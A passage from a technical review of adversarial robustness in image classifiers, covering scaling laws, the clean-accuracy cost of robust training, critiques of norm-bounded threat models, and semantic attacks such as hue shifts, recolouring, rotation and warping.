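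Wu and colleagues gained more from combining a larger network with longer training than from either change alone. Their small transformer scored 71.31% under AutoAttack after 2,000 epochs (an epoch is normally one pass through 50,000 images). A larger transformer trained for as many epochs scored 72.17%, and tripling the small one's training time raised its score to 72.52%. The large transformer reached 74.97% after 10,000 epochs. Wu and colleagues report this as a gain of 3.9 points over the best network of 2023, but the gain over the 73.71% of Bartoldson and colleagues is 1.26 points. Using a transformer does seem to help a little, since the small one at 2,000 epochs beat the 2023 WideResNet by 0.6 points with a little over half as much computation per image.

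While a diffusion model removes noise from a picture, its internal layers hold a description of what the picture shows, and later work has also used this description to train classifiers. Huang and colleagues freeze a diffusion model and train the classifier so that its internal description of an attacked image resembles the diffusion model's description of the original. With no synthetic images, this raised a WideResNet's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 55.27% to 57.71%, and its clean accuracy from 84.62% to 89.18%. The gain in robust accuracy is smaller when synthetic images are plentiful. With 50 million, a small transformer's robust accuracy rose from 71.31% to 72.03%. On ImageNet, the method raised one network's robust accuracy from 54.34% to 56.42%.

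As a control, Huang and colleagues replaced the diffusion model with a network of the same design trained to classify noisy images rather than clean them. Robust accuracy fell to 62.62%, below what the classifier achieved without such guidance. So the benefit depends on learning to generate images, and exposure to noise does not explain it.

### A scaling law for robustness

How much further could more images and larger networks take the scores? In 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues tried to answer this with a scaling law, a formula fitted to many training runs that predicts the result of runs nobody has done yet. They trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. In slightly simplified notation, their main formula is

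L = A / N^α + B(1 + FID)^s / D^β + E(1 + FID)^r

L is the loss on test images, which combines performance on clean and attacked versions. N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. FID (Fréchet inception distance) measures how far the synthetic images differ statistically from real ones, and 0 is a perfect match. The remaining letters are constants found by fitting. Enlarging the network shrinks the first term and adding images shrinks the second, but neither affects the third, E(1 + FID)^r, so the loss cannot fall below that term. Better synthetic images can lower this limit, but only to E.

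The formula also predicted the loss fairly well for two image generators that Bartoldson and colleagues had not used to fit it. Using it, they concluded that the record network of 2023 was too large for the number of images it had seen. A network less than a third of the size, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, scored 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the 2023 network. They reached their record of 73.71% by scaling up further, to 500 million training samples and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

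The long-range forecast was much less encouraging. With perfect synthetic images, they estimated that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, close to the human accuracy of about 90% they estimated from a small test of their own. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, nearly a billion times as many as their record run used, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors then available.

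Results since 2024 fit the prediction of slow growth. A year later, Wu and colleagues gained little more than a point with a much larger training effort than their own baseline's. No published score is near 90%, so nobody has been able to test the ceiling. The prediction of a ceiling also depends partly on the choice of formula. Bartoldson and colleagues tried a simpler power law with no built-in floor, which gave a loss of 0.50 at 10²⁵ operations for one set of synthetic images. Their other two formulas put the lowest achievable loss for those images at 0.55 or 0.56, however much computation one uses. The three formulas agree well enough within the range of the experiments, but they cannot all be right far outside it.

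The estimate of 10³⁰ operations is even less certain, because it depends on training methods and network designs staying the same. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted only WideResNets and suggested testing transformers next. They also called for more efficient training. Huang and colleagues' method is a modest example, since it raises accuracy without more images or a larger classifier.

The two groups disagree somewhat about image quality. Bartoldson and colleagues found that better synthetic images gave a lower loss at every level of computation. Huang and colleagues suspect that quality may not be the main reason synthetic images help, since these images are easier to classify than real ones and seem to lead networks to simpler internal representations. The case that quality matters is stronger for now, because Bartoldson and colleagues varied quality directly, while the evidence from Huang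 and colleagues is indirect.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robust classifiers usually report clean accuracy but seldom compare it with that of an ordinary classifier. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) makes this comparison for 186 robust models from RobustBench. The table shows how many percentage points lower their clean accuracy is, on average, than that of the best ordinary model for the dataset and that of an ordinary model with the same or a similar design.

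| Dataset and limit | Best ordinary model (%) | Gap to it, all robust models | Gap to it, ten most robust | Gap to similar design, all robust models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 99.50 | 12.01 | 5.85 | 7.59 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 99.50 | 7.71 | 5.70 | 3.50 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 96.08 | 29.47 | 21.21 | 17.47 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 91.00 | 17.88 | 13.06 | 8.52 |

The gap to the best ordinary model is the relevant one for somebody choosing a classifier today. It overstates how much robust training itself lowers accuracy, because the best ordinary models are often larger or of a newer design, and because the averages include robust models from as early as 2018. The comparison with similar designs is fairer, although Bunzel had to use a related design instead of the exact one for about half the models. With exact matches only, the average gaps range from 4.0 points (CIFAR-10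 under L2) to 14.0 points (CIFAR-100).

The newest networks do better than these averages. The transformers of Wu and colleagues, which Bunzel's data do not include, trail the best ordinary model by 3.7 points on CIFAR-10 under L∞ and by 13.6 on CIFAR-100. Even the smaller gap means more than eight times as many mistakes on unattacked images, with an error rate of 4.24% instead of 0.50%.

Combining a robust classifier with an ordinary one can also recover part of the clean accuracy lost in robust training, with little loss of robust accuracy, at least against the attacks tried so far. On CIFAR-100, a combination named MixedNUTS has a clean accuracy of 83.08%, nearly eight points above the RobustBench leader, and a robust accuracy of 41.80%, less than a point below the leader's.

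### Exponential misalignment

Salvatore and colleagues explain the remaining failures geometrically. They consider the set of all images that a network assigns to a given class, such as "cat", with more than 90% confidence. If this set extends in nearly every direction of image space, then a picture of a dog is never far from some image that the network confidently labels "cat", and an attacker can succeed by finding that image.

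To sample the set, they start with random noise and repeatedly adjust the pixel values to make "cat" more probable, stopping once the network is more than 90% confident. They then measure how many directions the resulting images spread out in, using the participation ratio:

dimension = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₙ²)

Each λ is the variance of the images along one of n perpendicular directions. With three directions of variance 1, the dimension is 3. With variances 10, 1 and 1, it is about 1.4, because most of the variation lies along one direction.

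The dimension was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. Salvatore and colleagues call this mismatch exponential misalignment, because volume tends to grow exponentially with dimension. Across the 18 networks they compared, the dimension fell as robust accuracy rose, but it was still about 250 for the most robust network. The trend was the same with a second way of estimating dimension and in a set of ImageNet networks. Nearly all the images grown from noise still look like noise to a person, though in a few classes of the more robust networks they show a recognisable dog or horse.

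The correlation is striking, but the sampling method may produce some of it. Each image starts as random noise, which varies in all 3,072 directions, and is adjusted until the network is confident. If a network is easy to fool, a tiny adjustment is enough, so the finished images keep almost all of that variation. A robust network requires larger adjustments, which remove more of it. The measured dimension may therefore partly be another measure of how easily the network can be fooled, rather than a separate cause.

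The comparison with people is also uneven. Salvatore and colleagues count every image a network would accept as a cat, including ones no camera would produce, but for people they count only real photographs. People also recognise a cat under faint noise of any pattern, so the full set of images they would call a cat also extends a short distance in every direction.

Salvatore and colleagues derive a causal link only in a simplified model, where the set of accepted images is an ellipsoid placed at random in image space. As the ellipsoid's dimension rises from near zero to the maximum, its average squared distance from a random point falls from about 500 to about 50, which supports the claim that higher-dimensional sets are easier to reach. However, the largest change allowed at 8/255 has a squared length of only about 3, so the model does not explain why attacks that small succeed.

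None of the 18 networks was trained to have a low dimension. Robust training might lower the dimension as a side effect that doesn't itself improve robustness. A direct test would reduce the dimension by some other means and check whether robust accuracy rises.

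## What does a test against one fixed threat model leave out?

Many changes that people barely notice, or notice and ignore, are far larger than the usual limits, so a robust accuracy score does not cover them.

### The size of ordinary changes

Adding 0.1 to all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, on a scale from 0 to 1, brightens it slightly. If no value goes above 1, the L∞ size of this change is 0.1, or 25.5/255, about three times the usual limit of 8/255. Its L2 size is 0.1 × √3072 ≈ 5.5, eleven times the usual limit of 0.5. The L2 limit allows a uniform brightening of only 0.009, a little over two of the 255 brightness steps.

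Shifting an image can change its pixel values even more. Suppose the left half of an image is black and the right half white, and the edge between them moves one pixel to the right. One column of 32 pixels turns from white to black, so 96 values (three per pixel) change by 1. The L∞ size of the change is 1, the largest possible, and the L2 size is √96 ≈ 9.8. Even if the two halves differ by only 0.2, the shift exceeds both limits.

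| Change to a 32 by 32 colour image | L∞ size | Multiple of 8/255 | L2 size | Multiple of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brighten every value by 0.1 | 25.5/255 | 3.2 | 5.5 | 11 |
| Shift a black-white edge by one pixel | 255/255 | 32 | 9.8 | 20 |
| Shift a faint edge (difference 0.2) by one pixel | 51/255 | 6.4 | 2.0 | 3.9 |

Raising ε until the ball includes such changes does not work. With an L∞ ε of 0.5, the ball around every image contains the same grey picture, with all pixel values at 0.5. A classifier can give that picture only one label, so its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 could not exceed 10%. To include the shifted black-white edge, ε would have to be 1, and the ball would then contain every possible image.

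In *Assessing Robustness via Score-Based Adversarial Image Generation*, Kollovieh, Gosch and colleagues (2024) show an attack that removed a small fish from a photograph of a tiger shark, after which the classifier changed its label to another kind of shark. The edit measures 188/255 under L∞ and 18.47 under L2. When they let Auto-PGD make changes of the same size, the L2 version looked obviously unnatural and the L∞ version destroyed the content of the picture. Meta AI describes another attack that alters only the lightness of an image and leaves its shapes and colours almost untouched.

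Adversarial training doesn't directly teach a classifier to handle images outside the perturbation balls, because its loss depends only on images inside them. Two networks that give the same scores inside the balls have the same loss, even if one mislabels every brightened image outside them and the other mislabels none. Training may still improve accuracy outside the balls, but only as a side effect.

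### Three separate risks

Developers may fit a defence to the attack used to evaluate it, since anyone can run AutoAttack repeatedly while tuning a network. Croce and colleagues invite outside attacks on RobustBench entries partly to discourage this. They also match each leaderboard's threat model to the one used in training, and count this as an advantage over earlier benchmarks. This match makes the comparison fair, but the leaderboard then measures how well networks resist the kind of perturbation they were trained to resist.

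Some theoretical guarantees are just as narrow. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) analyses a learner that can run one particular attack program during training and keeps a classifier once it has withstood enough of that program's attacks. The guarantee covers future attacks by the same program. The paper leaves open whether a similar guarantee is possible against a family of programs, or against one that changes over time.

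People may also read a score as a measure of security in general. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, raise this concern about certified defences, where words such as "guarantee" encourage that reading. A certificate shows only that nearby images get the same answer, not that the answer is right or that nobody has already altered the input. A classifier that gives every image the same label would be certified for every image, but useless. Robust accuracy avoids this problem because it counts only correct answers on labelled test images. But people can still assume that either measure covers more than it does. Lp certificates, for example, are unlikely to cover rotations and shifts, and someone who trusts the guarantee may see no need for other protection.

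Finally, an attacker can choose another kind of change. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), a set of lecture slides, warns that "real attacks will not be in the norm ball". Even switching to a closely related measure can be enough to fool a network. The slides mention one that was robust under L∞ but failed under L1, which adds up the absolute changes to all the values.

These risks need different remedies. A stronger attack inside the same ball exposes a defence fitted to AutoAttack, and a clear statement of the threat model should prevent the misreading. Neither remedy addresses attacks outside the ball.

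### The case against norm-bounded testing

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) give the most detailed criticism in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They found that well over fifty recent defence papers assumed essentially the same attacker, who receives a random test image and may change it by a small amount, as measured by some Lp norm. Many of these papers cited security as their motive, so Gilmer and colleagues looked for real systems that face such an attacker, and sorted possible attackers by what they may submit.

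| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with changes that nobody can detect | None found |
| A given input with any changes that preserve its content | A pirated broadcast of a boxing match, cropped or refilmed to evade a copyright detector |
| Any input that looks genuine to people | A disguise that gets a banned person past a face-recognition camera while guards watch |
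| Any input that carries the required content | Spam or malware |
| Any input at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

The small ball fits the first row best, but still badly, because shifting an image by one pixel is hard to see yet moves it far outside the ball. In the other rows, the attacker has no reason to keep the change small. For example, people watching a pirated boxing match will put up with an odd border around the picture. The favourite example in the literature was a stop sign, subtly altered so that a self-driving car would misread it. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that it is easier to knock the sign over, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and also happens by accident.

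They also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unmodified images until the classifier gets one wrong. Robust training can make this easier, because it often lowers clean accuracy. Mądry and colleagues saw clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 drop from 95.2% to 87.3%, which reduces the average number of random test images an attacker must submit to find a mistake from about 21 to about 8.

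Gilmer and colleagues tested a less restricted attack on the robust digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues, then the best available on that dataset. They treated every pixel within two steps of a bright stroke as part of the digit and let the attack change the rest of the image freely. The digits remained legible, but accuracy fell to 0%. A cruder attack, which used no knowledge of the network, drew a line across the image at a random angle and typically needed six tries to cause an error. These results show that a network with an excellent score could fail on clutter that would not confuse a human reader. They are consistent with the published robust accuracy, which covered only L∞ changes of up to 0.3.

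Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed with part of the argument. In his view, what matters is how often a deployed system will face an attacker, and whether its errors are easy to find and repeat. It is too optimistic to assume that attackers are never present and too pessimistic to assume that they always are. The choice then comes down to a break-even point. Let p be the share of images that an attacker has altered, and suppose that the ordinary network gets all of those wrong. With the figures of Mądry and colleagues, the robust network makes fewer mistakes overall if

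45.8 × p > (95.2 − 87.3) × (1 − p)

which holds when p is above about 15%. For the best CIFAR-10 transformer of Wu and colleagues, compared with the best ordinary classifier, the break-even point is about 5%. But this calculation still assumes that attackers stay inside the ball. Against a change that defeats both networks, the robust one has no advantage left to set against its lower clean accuracy.

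### A contest without a distance limit

As an alternative to testing within a ball, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* proposed a contest in which attackers could submit any image. Classifiers would have to tell birds from bicycles, which people find trivial. Defenders would publish their code and trained network, and attackers could then photograph real birds, render bicycles in 3D software or edit existing pictures. A single image would break a defence if the human judges agreed unanimously on what it showed and the classifier confidently gave the other answer.

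Classifiers could also abstain. To stop them from abstaining on everything, the rules let them decline at most 20% of a private set of clean images and required them to classify the rest correctly. Half of the prize money would go to the first defence to survive 90 days as an official target, and the other half to successful attackers.

In *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, Brown and Olsson (2018) announced a warm-up with fixed attacks before the full contest. The warm-up used 1,000 images with small L∞ changes, 1,000 rotated and shifted images, and 100 images with small L2 changes. The organisers expected some entries to do well on these attacks without resisting any others, and gave this as a reason for holding the full contest.

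The table shows three entries from the scoreboard of *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*. Each figure is the percentage of correct answers when the classifier may abstain on the 20% of images where its confidence is lowest.

| Entry | Clean | Rotations and shifts | L∞ attack | L2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet network, September 2018 | 100.0 | 92.2 | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| TRADES variant, January 2019 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 100.0 | 95.0 |
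| Qin and Uesato, December 2019 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The winning entry used a method from *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (Qin, Martens and colleagues, 2019), which trains the classifier so that its loss is almost linear near each image. Training can then use attacks that need less computation. According to Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, the organisers were still checking this entry and preparing the full contest in April 2020. The code repository for *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* last changed in September 2020, and its front page still describes the contest as about to launch. The warm-up therefore ended with a perfect score against three known attacks, but the contest's question went unanswered. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021) reports on a later competition that also dropped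 the distance limit.

### The case for a fixed ball

Supporters of the fixed ball agree that it is unrealistic. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call it "highly limited" in their guide, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, and Zhao describes it as "a threat model, not a complete theory of perceptual similarity". The two sides also share members. Goodfellow and Carlini both co-wrote the contest proposal and the guide, and Goodfellow also co-wrote the criticism.

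Carlini and colleagues mainly argue that a claim of robustness needs a precise limit before anyone can test it. Without one, a defender can dismiss any successful attack as unfair, or an attacker can refute any defence by replacing the whole picture. They therefore hold that an attack outside the stated threat model is useful research but does not "break" the defence. By that standard, the background attack on the digit classifier revealed a limitation but did not disprove the original claim.

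A precise limit also makes tests easy to automate and repeat. If ε is small enough, every image in the ball keeps the label of the original, so a program can generate and grade millions of attacks without human help. By contrast, the bird-or-bicycle contest needed several people to judge each attack. Because the ball has an exact mathematical description, researchers can also search it with gradients and sometimes prove that it contains no adversarial example.

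Research on language models shows what can happen without such a limit. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares attacks on image classifiers with attempts to make language models produce harmful text, where almost any input is allowed. Researchers there have trouble agreeing on what counts as a successful attack, and people still find better attacks than automated searches do. Rando and colleagues conclude that progress has become harder to measure. Part of the difficulty comes from text itself and from the vagueness of "harmful", so an unrestricted test of image classifiers might be easier to run. Still, the comparison supports the view that a narrow problem with a clear score is valuable.

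The last argument is that robustness inside the ball is necessary for robustness to stronger attackers. An attacker who can make large changes can usually make small ones too, so a classifier that fails inside the ball also fails against the stronger attacker. The best CIFAR-10 classifier still fails on a quarter of the test images at 8/255, so it is hard to call the problem too easy. But the argument does not hold for every attacker. Someone who can only turn an object in front of a camera cannot adjust single pixel values, and a network might resist that person perfectly while failing at 8/255. Carlini and colleagues say only that failure inside the ball "almost certainly" implies failure in more realistic settings.

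Even where the condition is necessary, a network can score better on it without doing better elsewhere. Gilmer and colleagues recall that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy meant the small ball as a toy problem whose solution might generalise to harder ones. The best solutions instead optimised the toy score directly, and Gilmer and colleagues saw little sign that they generalised. The practical disagreement is therefore about how much of the robustness a network gains inside the ball extends beyond it.

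### A bound on the loss outside the ball

*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) treats this question mathematically. A learner is a training method that takes labelled images and a source threat model S, and returns a classifier f. The attacker uses a target threat model T, which the learner never sees and which allows everything in S and more. S(x) and T(x) are the sets of images that each threat model allows the attacker to make from an image x, including x itself. For either threat model N, L_N(f) is the highest loss among the images in N(x), averaged over images x. Adversarial training tries to lower this loss. Since T allows more than S, L_T can never be smaller than L_S, and the aim is to limit the gap between them.

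Dai and colleagues split the classifier into a feature extractor h, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a final stage that turns those numbers into class scores. The quantity that controls the gap is the variation, the largest distance between the features of any two allowed versions of a picture, averaged over pictures:

V(h, N) = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over x₁, x₂ in N(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ ]

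The bound is then

L_T(f) − L_S(f) ≤ ρ × σ × V(h, T)

The constant σ limits how fast the scores change with the features, and ρ limits how fast the loss changes with the scores. Since S(x) contains x, the worst loss in S(x) is at least the loss on x. The gap for one image is therefore at most the difference in loss between x and the worst image in T(x). That difference is at most ρσ times the distance between the two images' features. Both images lie in T(x), so the variation bounds this distance.

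Two linear classifiers show what the bound captures. In each, the only feature is the score, and the absolute weights sum to 20, as in the earlier example with cats and dogs. Classifier A's positive and negative weights cancel, while all of classifier B's weights are positive. An L∞ attack at 8/255 can move either score by up to 0.63 in each direction, so both have a source variation of about 1.25. Suppose T also allows the attacker to brighten or darken the whole picture by up to 0.1. This moves the score by up to 0.1 times the plain sum of the weights, which is 0 for A and 20 for B, so the variation stays at 1.25 for A but rises to 4 for B. A picture with a margin of 1 is safe from the 8/255 attack on both classifiers, so no test inside the ball would reveal that darkening it by 0.1 flips B's answer and leaves A's unchanged.

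The learner cannot compute V(h, T) without knowing T, so Dai and colleagues ask whether the source variation can limit the target variation, through what they call an expansion function. In the linear example, the target variation is never more than about 3.2 times the source variation, whatever the weights. B's target variation equals this limit, while A's is less than a third of it. If S contains only the unaltered image, as in ordinary training, the source variation is always zero and in general no such function exists.

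Dai and colleagues prove that an expansion function exists between Lp balls for linear feature extractors whose sensitivity does not differ too much between directions. They have no such proof for neural networks, so they measured 315 saved versions of a small CIFAR-10 network for each source threat model. In all four combinations of L∞ and L2 limits that they plotted, a straight line with a fairly small slope bounded the target variation. They acknowledge that the bound can be loose and may predict the actual loss poorly.

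The theory suggests keeping the source variation small, so Dai and colleagues added a penalty on it to adversarial training at L∞ 8/255. The small network's robust accuracy rose from 28.09% to 33.69% at 12/255, but only from 47.47% to 48.84% at 8/255. Clean accuracy fell from 82.83% to 72.91%. The penalty did not help when the attacker could use either the original L∞ changes or L2 changes of up to 1. Robust accuracy was then 24.94% without the penalty and 24.38% with it.

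## How do attacks that change colour, angle and shape affect robust classifiers?

An attacker can write a formula that tints, tilts or stretches a picture, then search for settings that make a classifier mislabel it. Robust training at the usual L∞ limits protects against slight recolouring but gives little protection against rotation, warping or unrestricted changes of hue. In one test, combining several such changes with L∞ noise reduced the accuracy of every classifier trained only on L∞ noise to 4% or less.

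### Shifting hue and saturation

*Semantic Adversarial Examples* (Hosseini and Poovendran, 2018) describes one of the simplest semantic attacks, which Fazlija and colleagues call the first colour-based unrestricted attack. The attack represents each pixel by its hue (position on the colour wheel), saturation (how colourful it is) and value (the largest of its red, green and blue numbers). It has only two settings, the amount added to every pixel's hue and the amount added to every pixel's saturation, and it leaves the values unchanged.

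Rotating the hue of an orange pixel (red 200, green 100, blue 50) by a third of the colour wheel turns it green (red 50, green 200, blue 100), with the same saturation and the same value of 200. Its red channel changes by 150 brightness steps, nearly nineteen times the usual limit of 8.

The attack needs no gradients. It tries up to 1,000 random pairs of hue and saturation shifts and stops at the first pair that causes a mistake. The hue shift can take any value, but the range of saturation shifts starts at zero and widens with each try, which makes natural-looking saturation more likely. Hosseini and Poovendran expect the correct label to stay the same because people identify objects more by shape than by colour, and the attack doesn't change shapes.

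This attack reduced the accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network from 93.6% to 5.7%, and it reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' robust network from 87.3% to 8.4%. Robust training therefore made almost no difference, even though the attacker controlled only two numbers instead of all 3,072 colour values in the image.

### A learned colour mapping

Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, allow colour changes that are more flexible but much smaller. Their attack, ReColorAdv, learns a single function that maps each colour in an image to a new one. It can darken the greens and lighten the reds, but pixels that started with the same colour still match afterwards.

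The function is a table of 16 × 32 × 32 = 16,384 reference colours, with interpolation for the colours in between. The table uses CIELUV, a colour system in which equal distances look roughly equally large to people. On a scale from 0 to 1, no coordinate of a reference colour may move by more than 0.06. Within that limit, the attack uses gradient steps to minimise

attack loss + λ × Σ ‖(shift of colour j) − (shift of colour k)‖₂

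The attack loss falls as the correct class's score drops relative to the highest score among the wrong classes. The sum runs over neighbouring colours in the table, so it penalises a function that moves similar colours in different directions. The attack preserves outlines and shading and changes colours only slightly, so there is a stronger case that the label still applies than there is with free hue shifts.

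Converting every picture to black and white does little to stop the colour attack, because the attack can still change lightness. An ordinary network that Laidlaw and Feizi trained on black-and-white images kept only 4.1% accuracy under attack, about the same as the 3.0% of one trained in colour.

### Rotation and translation

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) rotate an image by up to 30° and shift it by up to about 10% of its width and height, which is 3 pixels on CIFAR-10. The attacker chooses the angle, the horizontal shift and the vertical shift. People still recognise a tilted, off-centre truck, so the correct label should stay the same.

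With so few numbers to choose, the researchers could search a grid of 31 angles and 5 × 5 shifts, or 775 versions of each picture. They compared this search with taking 200 gradient steps from a random start and with picking the worst of ten random versions. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Search method | Ordinary network (%) | L∞-trained network (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 92.62 | 80.21 |
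| Gradient steps | 62.69 | 33.24 |
| Worst of ten random versions | 20.13 | 19.38 |
| Full grid | 2.80 | 6.02 |

Gradient steps, the strongest attack inside an ε-ball, were worse than ten random guesses at finding rotations and shifts that fool a classifier. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift and found many low peaks, where a search that only climbs gets stuck. The gradient search also wrongly made the ordinary network look almost twice as robust as the L∞-trained one, whereas the grid search put the L∞-trained network slightly ahead.

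Shifts alone did much less damage than rotations. The L∞-trained network kept 59.02% accuracy when the grid contained only shifts, and 20.98% when it contained only rotations. The loss of corners that rotation pushes out of the frame does not explain the failures, because an ordinary network still fell from 91.81% to 6.55% when images had a black border wide enough to keep everything in view.

On handwritten digits, L∞ training made the network more vulnerable to the grid attack. The attack reduced an ordinary network's accuracy from 99.31% to 26.02%, and an L∞-trained network's from 98.65% to 1.20%.

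### Smooth warping

*Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) introduced StAdv, an attack that can move each part of a picture separately, whereas rotation moves them all together. StAdv gives every pixel of the new image a small arrow that points to a place in the original, and copies the colour from there. If the arrow ends between pixels, the attack takes a weighted average of the four nearest ones. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so the attack optimises 2,048 numbers, two for each arrow.

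Xiao and colleagues set no hard limit on the arrows. They minimise

attack loss + τ × Σ ‖(arrow at pixel p) − (arrow at pixel q)‖

where the sum covers neighbouring pixels. Moving the whole picture sideways costs nothing, because all the arrows are then equal, while tearing an edge apart costs a lot. The label should survive because smooth bending preserves the structure of an object.

People compared an original ImageNet-style photograph with its warped version, side by side for two seconds, and chose which looked more realistic. They chose the warped one 47% of the time, close to the 50% expected if they could not tell the difference. But those images only had to fool an ordinary network, and fooling a robust one probably requires stronger warping. Against two CIFAR-10 networks trained with PGD, StAdv succeeded on 49.19% and 31.6% of images, roughly twice the success rate of pixel attacks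 limited to 8/255. Because StAdv sets no hard limit on warping, its success rates depend on τ and on how long the search runs.

Laidlaw and Feizi tested warping, recolouring and L∞ noise of 8/255, separately and together, on the same CIFAR-10 networks. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Attack | Ordinary network | Trained on L∞ noise | Trained with TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2 | 84.8 | 84.4 |
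| L∞ noise | 0.0 | 30.6 | 53.6 |
| Recolouring | 3.0 | 50.6 | 59.2 |
| Warping | 0.9 | 16.0 | 26.6 |
| Recolouring and noise | 0.0 | 8.9 | 22.0 |
| Warping and noise | 0.0 | 2.7 | 8.6 |
| All three | 0.0 | 2.2 | 5.7 |

Robust training helped considerably against recolouring, although neither robust network had trained on it. This fits with how the attack works, since it changes pixel values by small amounts without moving anything in the image, much as L∞ noise does. A version that worked with red, green and blue values did even less harm. It lowered the TRADES network's accuracy only from 84.4% to 81.3%, although it could change each value by up to 25 brightness steps. Training on noise helped less against warping, which moves parts of the image.

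Some pictures withstand noise and recolouring separately but not together. On the TRADES network, noise alone lowers accuracy by 30.8 percentage points and recolouring alone by 25.2. If the two attacks fooled entirely different images, the network would still classify 28.4% correctly, but under the combined attack it classified only 22.0% correctly. Laidlaw and Feizi prove that combining a uniform change to the whole picture with small changes to individual pixels produces pictures that neither can produce alone. For example, suppose a photograph is darkened by 10% and one pixel is then brightened by 8 steps. Noise limited to 8 steps per pixel could not produce this picture, because darkening takes a pixel from 200 down to 180, and darkening alone could not single out one pixel.

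### Colours and textures from other photographs

Rotating every hue by the same angle can produce green skies and blue faces. Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2020), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, keep the colours plausible by using a network that colourises black-and-white photographs. The network receives the picture's lightness and a few coloured dots as hints. The attack adjusts the dots' colours and positions until the classifier outputs a chosen wrong class.

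The attack begins with 50 hints that carry the original colours, rather than applying a numerical limit. The hints come from regions where the colourising network predicts the colour with high confidence, so a road tends to stay grey, while an umbrella may turn from red to blue. Lightness does not change, so shapes remain visible.

Their texture attack changes the victim image directly. It finds a similar photograph from the target class and describes that photograph's texture statistically, by measuring how visual features occur together. It then changes the victim image to match that texture, stopping after a small fixed number of steps, before the result starts to look like a painting.

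The changes to pixel values are large. In one version of the colour attack, the largest change averaged 0.448 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 114 brightness steps. Yet when people compared the altered image with the original for three seconds, they picked the altered one as real 47.3% of the time. They did so 43.3% of the time for a texture attack and 33.2% for pixel noise of up to 0.347.

Evidence about robust classifiers is limited, because Bhattad and colleagues made the images to fool an ordinary ResNet-50 and then tested them on an adversarially trained ResNet-152. The colour attack fooled the robust network on 12.5% of images, compared with 14.1% for an ordinary ResNet-152, and the texture attack fooled it on 2.1%, compared with 10.9%. Robust training greatly reduced the success of the texture attack but only slightly reduced that of the colour attack. An attacker with access to the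 robust network's weights would presumably do better.

### Six changes in sequence

Real photographs often differ in several ways at once. *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022) combines five semantic changes with L∞ noise.

| Change | What the attack does | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Hue | shifts every pixel's hue by one angle | the whole colour wheel |
| Saturation | multiplies every saturation by one factor | 0.7 to 1.3 |
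| Brightness | adds one amount to every value (scale 0 to 1) | −0.2 to 0.2 |
| Contrast | multiplies every value by one factor | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Rotation | turns the image about its centre | −10° to 10° |
| L∞ noise | changes each value separately | 8/255 on CIFAR-10, 4/255 on ImageNet |

The attack keeps each semantic change within moderate limits, except for hue, which can vary as freely as in the attack by Hosseini and Poovendran. These limits are the only safeguard against changing the image's correct label. Each change has one setting, such as the angle of rotation, and the attack takes ten steps of PGD on that setting instead of on the pixel values. It then applies the next change to the altered image, and stops as soon as the classifier makes a mistake.

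In one example, they gave an ImageNet photograph of a warplane to a network trained with the method of Mądry and colleagues. When they applied the noise first, followed by hue, saturation, rotation, brightness and contrast, the network still recognised the warplane. When they instead changed the hue and saturation, rotated the picture, and then computed the noise, the network got it wrong.

On the ImageNet network, all five semantic changes did more damage when applied before the noise than after it. A likely reason is that the attack computes the noise for one exact picture, and rotating that picture afterwards moves and blurs the noise. The effect is clearest with contrast. Multiplying all values by 0.7 and then adding noise of 4/255 gives the same result as adding noise of 5.7/255 and then dimming the picture. If the noise of 4/255 is added first, dimming weakens it along with everything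 else. Contrast followed by noise defeated 58.2% of the images the network had classified correctly, noise followed by contrast defeated 48.8%, and noise alone defeated 46.3%.

Six changes have 6! = 720 possible orders, too many to try for every image. The attack therefore keeps a six-by-six table of weights, with a row for each position in the sequence and a column for each change. At each position, it applies all six changes separately and blends the results using the weights in that row. The final blend depends smoothly on the weights, so the gradient of the loss shows which change would raise the loss most at each position. The attack updates the weights, rescales them so that every row and column adds up to 1, and converts them into a new order that uses each change once. It repeats this for up to five rounds.

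On the CIFAR-10 network trained with the method of Mądry and colleagues, the full attack reduced accuracy to 10.8% when the order was random and to 3.7% when it was learned.

### Effects on existing robust classifiers

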